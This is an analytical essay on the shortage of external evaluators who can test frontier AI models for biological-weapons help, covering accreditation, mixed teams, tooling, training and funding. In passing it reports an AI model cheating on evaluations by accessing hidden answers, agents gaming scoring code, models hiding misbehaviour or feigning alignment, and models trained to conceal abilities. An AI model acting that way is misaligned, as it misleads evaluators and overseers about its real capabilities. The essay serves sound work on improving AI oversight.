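Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. Whoever chooses an evaluator therefore has little to go on, and a law that required a "certified evaluator" today would require a credential nobody can hold. Some related standards do exist, such as ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that audit how companies manage AI, but a firm could meet it without being able to test whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

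A strict rule makes assessments harder to arrange, so fewer take place, but it helps keep out assessors who may miss a dangerous ability and then wrongly reassure everyone else. How strict the rule should be depends partly on who picks the assessor from the qualified pool.

Suppose there are 40 models a year, each with a dangerous ability that its developer has missed. Ten strong organisations would each find such an ability 80% of the time, and 30 weak ones would each find it 30% of the time. Each organisation can do four assessments a year. A strict rule admits six of the strong organisations and excludes all the weak ones, but it also wrongly excludes the other four strong ones because they lack formal credentials. A loose rule admits all the organisations.

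| Rule and choice of assessor | Abilities found | Missed by an assessor | Never assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 19 | 5 | 16 |
| Loose, chosen at random | 17 | 23 | 0 |
| Loose, developers choose the strongest | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Loose, developers choose the weakest | 12 | 28 | 0 |

With these guesses, the strict rule finds slightly more than the loose rule does when developers choose at random among all 40 organisations. The strict rule also leaves 16 models known to have had no outside assessment, whereas random choice under the loose rule leaves 23 that appear to have passed. But the loose rule does best if developers choose the strongest assessors and worst if they choose the most lenient.

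Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI companies will choose evaluators who go easy on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they note, banks that didn't get a top credit rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that a separate body assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that companies contribute to. Neither Illinois nor California does this. Both states ban making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but that wouldn't stop an auditor from being lenient to win next year's contract.

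The comparison with credit ratings may not fit an embedded evaluator such as METR as well, because METR has grants and a reputation that a lenient report could damage. It fits a commercial auditor better, particularly if the auditor's only likely customers for this work are a few large developers.

A regulator could also set different requirements for different tasks. Kalkar and colleagues recommend designating organisations for defined categories of work, starting with what an authority can verify now, such as technical and domain expertise and written quality procedures. The EU Code already ties expertise to each risk in a similar way. Illinois could let an ordinary compliance firm check publication dates and internal controls while requiring a qualified specialist to judge the developer's claims about biological weapons. Far more firms could do the compliance checks, and the state would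 need the scarce specialists only for the weapons claims.

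## Can teams, tools or training supply the missing combination?

Evaluation teams already divide technical work. A virologist can write the questions while an engineer runs the model, and neither has to master the other's field. This works for most steps of an assessment, but a few decisions require someone to think about the biology and the model's set-up together.

### One person or a team

The British and American institutes both use mixed teams, and the American one has borrowed specialists from other agencies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may also use outsiders to fill gaps in their own expertise, which the Forum calls "supplementation". The outsiders design specialised tests or provide extra staff during busy periods. The Forum thinks they may be particularly useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack data as well as expertise.

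A mixed team lets evaluators who have both skills contribute to more assessments. Suppose 20 of them each work 220 days a year, and an assessment takes 60 days of work. If they do everything themselves, they can complete about 73 assessments a year. If specialists do most of the work and consult them for ten days per assessment, they can support 440. Much of those ten days should probably go into test design, because the Forum finds design reviews most valuable while evaluators can still change the test. But a design review can't catch faults that appear only when someone runs the test, so the dual-skilled evaluators would have to save a few days for reading failed attempts.

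Organisations can combine skills in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues would let a consortium or specialist subcontractors do work that no single organisation can do, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. Being accountable gives the lead a reason to check its partners' work, but it can't do so without understanding that work. A firm of AI engineers would notice if a virology subcontractor had left out half the test records, but might not notice if the questions covered an unimportant step.

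The outside assessments that developers arranged in 2026 mostly divide the work by subject. They do not pair a SecureBio biologist with a METR elicitation specialist, so each organisation still has to find both skills for its own subject.

### Why did the model fail?

In a made-up example of how a competent team can go wrong, an AI agent receives a DNA sequence from a harmless soil bacterium. It must search a database for related organisms, choose the closest relative and plan a laboratory check based on that choice. It fails in 18 of 20 attempts. The cause could be missing knowledge, a poor tool or a flawed question.

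The transcripts show that the search returned 400 records in alphabetical order. To save space, the scaffold passed only the first 50 to the model, which chose the best of those and based the rest of its plan on it. An engineer sees a tool that ran without errors and a routine step to shorten long output, like the one METR had to add to its own scaffold, while a biologist sees a choice that no trained person would make. Both conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, and their agreement makes this mistaken conclusion look more certain. Someone who understood both the scaffold and the biology would be more likely to ask whether the correct record was among the 50.

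The team can test this by giving the model the full list and restarting it from that step. Suppose that before this test, the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the model lacks the knowledge, a 30% chance that the tool is at fault and a 20% chance that the question is flawed. A restarted run would succeed 10%, 80% or 5% of the time under these three explanations. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Cause | Before the test | If the restarted run succeeds | If it fails |
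|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Poor tool | 30% | 80% | 9% |
| Flawed question | 20% | 3% | 27% |

A success would strongly suggest that the tool was the problem. A failure would nearly rule that out, but would leave a substantial chance that the question is flawed, perhaps because biologists have reclassified the bacterium since someone wrote the official answer. In that case, two biologists who haven't seen the official answer could try the question. The engineer can help by pointing out that the model gave the same "wrong" answer nearly every time, which would be odd if it were guessing.

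When the American and British institutes first tested a model together in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below human experts on biology research questions. With bioinformatics tools, it beat them in some cases, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Its score without the tools would have been a poor guide to what a user with the tools could do.

An engineer and a biologist can carry out every check in the made-up example if one of them thinks of it. Suppose an assessment contains ten decisions that need discussion, and each specialist has a 70% chance of recognising each one. If their oversights are independent, both miss a given decision 9% of the time, and the team misses at least one of the ten 61% of the time. Adding a reviewer with both skills who catches 80% of what the others miss would cut this to about 17%. The benefit would be smaller if the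 reviewer tended to miss the same things as the specialists.

Teams can therefore supply much of the combination within weeks, if suitable specialists are free. They work best when at least one member knows enough about the other field to ask probing questions, which takes far less training than mastering both fields. Anthropic wants something similar from its outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company's expertise condition includes being able to notice when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned.

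The institutes' experience shows that mixed teams can do the work, but not how many errors they miss. Researchers could measure this by giving mixed teams and people with both skills the same records of failed runs whose causes are known, and comparing their diagnoses.

### Tools that reduce the skill needed

Shared software can take over much of the engineering in elicitation. Inspect, an open-source package from UK AISI, provides ready-made parts for loading questions, running a model with tools, scoring its answers and recording each step, so a biologist can start from a standard scaffold instead of building one. METR found that two developers' own coding tools did not significantly beat its general-purpose scaffolds, which suggests that a standard set-up can be good enough, at least for software tasks. This may not hold everywhere, since Starace found large differences between scaffolds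 on research tasks.

Users of the software still have to judge how many attempts match the attacker, how many tokens to allow and whether a failed run shows a real limit. The shortened list of records in the example could easily be a default in a standard tool. A fault in a shared default affects every organisation that uses it, although it is also easier to correct once somebody finds it.

Developers can reduce the work further by supplying a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, along with the prompts, tools and settings that get the most out of it. They know their models best, and an outside biologist could begin testing within days. But if the developer does the elicitation, the outsider no longer provides an independent check on whether it was thorough enough.

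Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of tasks with the best available set-up, but only 40% with its developer's set-up. Three outside organisations that use the developer's set-up might report 39%, 40% and 42%. Their close agreement would suggest that the developer had scored the tests correctly, but all three results would have the same elicitation gap of about 20 percentage points.

The Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside test. In a replication, outsiders repeat the developer's own test, using the same prompts and scoring as far as possible. This can uncover errors in how the developer ran the test, biased scoring or unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. In a "robustness" assessment, outsiders choose their own methods, so they can also find that the developer's methods were weak. A developer-supplied set-up is well suited to replication, but a robustness assessment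 needs people who can do their own elicitation.

An outsider could get part of the benefit of both by starting with the developer's set-up and spending some of the budget on trying to beat it. If a week of work on the tasks the model narrowly failed adds only a point or two, the developer's result looks more reliable. A gain of 15 points would cast doubt on it. The outsider would need permission to change the set-up and enough information to know what the developer has already tried. The Forum warns that full replication may be impossible when a developer's techniques would reveal sensitive capabilities or company secrets. The outsider might then receive a well-prepared model but be unable to judge how well the developer had prepared it.

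### AI agents as evaluators

AI agents could supply some elicitation skill and some domain expertise. They can try thousands of prompts, read long transcripts and draft questions, and a biologist working without an engineer could ask one to repair a broken tool. They also have a good deal of domain knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, outscored every individual expert on SecureBio's written tests, so an engineer could ask such a model whether a laboratory plan makes sense.

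Recent results are least encouraging on judgement. When METR and Redwood's researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach, they found their AI agents much less reliable than people. Reflection AI's automatic markers gave little credit to approaches that the marking guide didn't list. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol still needed human input on sensitive tasks. An agent can help an engineer check facts today, but it is a poor substitute for a biologist's judgement about which step would stop an attacker.

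Reading transcripts is probably the best use of agents for now, because people can check a sample of the results. Suppose a test produces 1,000 runs, 50 of which contain a hidden fault, and an AI reader flags 80% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. People then read about 88 runs instead of 1,000, but ten faulty runs remain among the 912 that the AI reader passed. If people also read 100 of those 912 runs, chosen at random, they have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Finding one would show them that the AI reader misses faults, and larger samples would help them estimate how many.

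An agent that does the eliciting needs closer supervision. If its only instruction is to raise another model's score, it may succeed by leaking the answers or exploiting the scoring code. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information, so the concern is realistic. Hiding some tasks and their answers from the agent would help, because a trick that works only on leaked answers shouldn't raise the score on the hidden tasks.

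Using AI to write tests has a similar weakness. If a model writes biology questions and a closely related model answers them, the two may make the same mistakes, and a wrong answer that matched a wrong answer key would be marked correct. Experiments can settle some questions, but they take time and money, and checking the others still requires someone who knows the subject.

Using AI to assess AI may also become riskier. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools for observing them as critical to security. A model that conceals misbehaviour could deceive an AI transcript reader, especially if developers trained both on similar data. It can deceive human readers too, but they are less likely to share its blind spots.

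### Retraining specialists

Biologists trained in elicitation would already have the skill that takes longer to learn. A virologist with ten years of lab experience could probably learn within months to run standard test software, spot a refusal and recognise when a token limit has ended a run. Training an engineer in virology would take years. In cybersecurity, it matters less which group is trained because the two skills overlap more.

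These estimates are based on the nature of the work, because Kalkar and colleagues ask policymakers to invest in training without estimating how long it takes. The organisers of a fellowship could measure this at little expense by having trainees and experienced evaluators diagnose the same set of failed runs every few months, and recording how long trainees took to catch up. They could also publish where trainees worked two years later, since those who join developers do little for outside assessment.

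Short courses can reach many people when the content is simple enough. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The training is for commercial use and may teach people to write clear prompts and connect tools, which helps with elicitation. But learning to use Claude well does not teach an office worker how a security test fails or what a virologist does at the bench.

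### Testing the evaluators

A certificate could help an employer recognise a biologist who has learned elicitation, although it wouldn't teach the skill. Kalkar and colleagues borrow their approach to certification from forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests to show how well their staff analyse evidence. An AI evaluator would have to show that they can design a test, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Where possible, organisers would slip simulated cases into ordinary work, so that evaluators couldn't make a special effort for the exam.

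Researchers already have a way to build such a test for elicitation. They can train models to hide an ability, as in *The Elicitation Game*, then ask candidates to bring it out, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The exam has to be fairly long, however. If a strong evaluator finds a hidden ability 80% of the time and a weak one finds it 50% of the time, their chances of passing are:

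| Models in the exam | Pass mark | Strong evaluator passes | Weak evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% |

With five models, the exam fails a quarter of the strong evaluators and passes almost a fifth of the weak ones. With twenty, it works much better but could take each candidate weeks. Like that study, the exam would also be limited by its use of artificial hidden abilities.

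Domain expertise needs a separate exam. Candidates could examine records of real laboratory projects that went wrong, chosen because the cause was later established, and say which fault mattered most. To test both skills together, examiners could plant a single fault in an agent's run, such as a shortened database result or an outdated official answer, and ask candidates what went wrong.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest a general credential for evaluators, with versions for particular sectors and regular renewal. Their example is a privacy qualification that professionals renew every two years. Renewal every two years may be too infrequent for elicitation, since the practitioner interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that most evaluation methods for AI agents were new. Evaluators might need a short practical test whenever methods change substantially, while a certification in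 virology could stay valid for longer.

An evaluator can know how to apply a method that isn't sound. A certified evaluator might run a biology quiz perfectly and report an accurate score that has little bearing on whether a novice could grow a virus. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of what each method can measure, like those forensic scientists have done on their own techniques. Such studies could take a while. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that more autonomous systems bring in many more sources of variation.

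Kalkar and colleagues propose designating organisations for defined kinds of work, which could put partly trained people to use sooner. A biologist with three months of elicitation training might qualify to read the transcripts of a virology test before they could design one. The designating body would check a random sample of assignments, along with especially serious cases and credible complaints. An organisation whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. These checks would reveal errors that a written exam might miss, but the reviewers would have to understand both elicitation and the domain. At first, they would probably have to come from the same small group of people who do the assessments.

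### Does money create experts?

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay the commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more to spend than it did. Hiring has been harder than raising money. Before METR secured the $71 million, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was talent, not money, as Business Standard reports. METR then had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

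If each employee costs $700,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, the new commitments would pay for a staff of 35 for nearly three years. Barnes's account is therefore plausible for METR. The account may also reflect how experienced METR wants its researchers to be, since people who would first need a year's training don't help an employer that needs researchers now.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem was partly money and that evaluators needed a workable business model. He and Barnes may both be right, because METR's donors don't pay for the whole field. A small biosecurity group might know several virologists it wants to train but lack the budget to do it.

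In the short run, extra money mostly moves existing experts between employers. In the earlier calculation with guessed inputs, 60 of the 100 dual-skilled people worked for developers and 20 were available for independent testing. If better pay persuaded six of the 60 to leave, and conflicts of interest or a lack of clearance ruled out three of those six, the number available would rise only from 20 to 23. Offering the original 20 higher pay to change employers would not increase that number.

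AI developers also compete for academic experts. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a series of economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. Median salaries for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. None of these people are virologists or penetration testers, but a university biologist could face a similar choice.

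Hashim thinks access to the technology may tempt people to join developers even more than pay does. If so, giving outside evaluators employee-level access could also help them recruit, because researchers would no longer have to join a developer to see how its newest models work. This would help less in biology as long as biosecurity evaluators have only the lowest level of access.

Funding can produce more evaluators with both skills when it pays for the time people spend learning. A grant that covers a virologist's salary during six months of elicitation training adds someone to the pool, whereas a higher salary for an existing evaluator may not. Higher pay could also influence which careers students choose, but that would take much longer to have an effect, particularly for work that requires years in a laboratory.

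### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest planned investment comes from Anthropic and Accenture, which each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined average of at least $400 million a year would pay for about 570 people at $700,000 each. That is more than the few hundred who worked on frontier AI safety at specialised non-profits and government institutes in January. The companies could hardly hire that many experienced evaluators from those organisations, so they would have to train new ones, bring in people from other fields or spend much of the money on something else, such as computing.

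Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will test and red-team models, assess their alignment and examine their safeguards. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The description of the partnership doesn't mention biologists or offensive security specialists. The money could pay for them, but the plan is better evidence that the partnership will add elicitation capacity than that it will add domain expertise.

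Accenture's independence is also in dispute. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the conditions for embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings, AFP reports in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The group builds services around Claude, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales.

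Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It also says that outside evaluation doesn't reduce its own responsibility for safety. ITPro reports in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that the partnership isn't exclusive, so Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will offer the service to other developers.

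Urgency is a reasonable defence of direct payment for a limited period, since a new public fund would take time to set up. It is a weaker answer to the objection about the joint business group, which would remain even if somebody else paid for the evaluations. Other evaluators can check some of Accenture's conclusions, but only if they have comparable access to the same models.

Independent funding doesn't end such disputes either. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. The Indian Express reports in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that METR also receives free computing credits from the major developers in return for helping to test their models. Credits are less of a concern than a shared sales business,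 but an evaluator that couldn't afford to replace them might still hesitate to anger the developers.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that developers would have to pay into by law. A designating body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay one for each assessment. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Fees would depend on factors such as the assessment's expected workload and complexity. Developers would pay in advance so that they couldn't withhold money after a bad result.

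Their model is the American system for overseeing financial auditors, which collects compulsory fees from public companies. They also cite the fees drug companies pay for the official review of new medicines. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up but less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

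Most of the fund would pay for assessments that would happen anyway, which adds no new skills. Part would go to grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that many evaluators can use. Suppose eight developers contributed an average of $25 million each a year. The total would be $200 million, about what Anthropic alone expects to spend on average. If a tenth went to training and each trainee cost $200,000 a year, the fund could train 100 people at a time. The administrator could reserve many of these places for biologists, who don't receive developers' current funding for alignment work, and require trainees to work for an outside evaluator for a period.

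Another part of the fund would be reserved for repeating assessments, investigating incidents and retesting models after a developer has fixed a problem. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block this work. Few organisations now have a reason to do these independent checks, but funding them would also increase demand for the same scarce evaluators.

A compulsory fund needs new legislation and an administrator that can match evaluators to assessments, so it is unlikely to help for several years. It also works better with more organisations to choose from. If only two could competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the administrator would mostly alternate between them, although neither would depend on the developer's goodwill for its next assignment.
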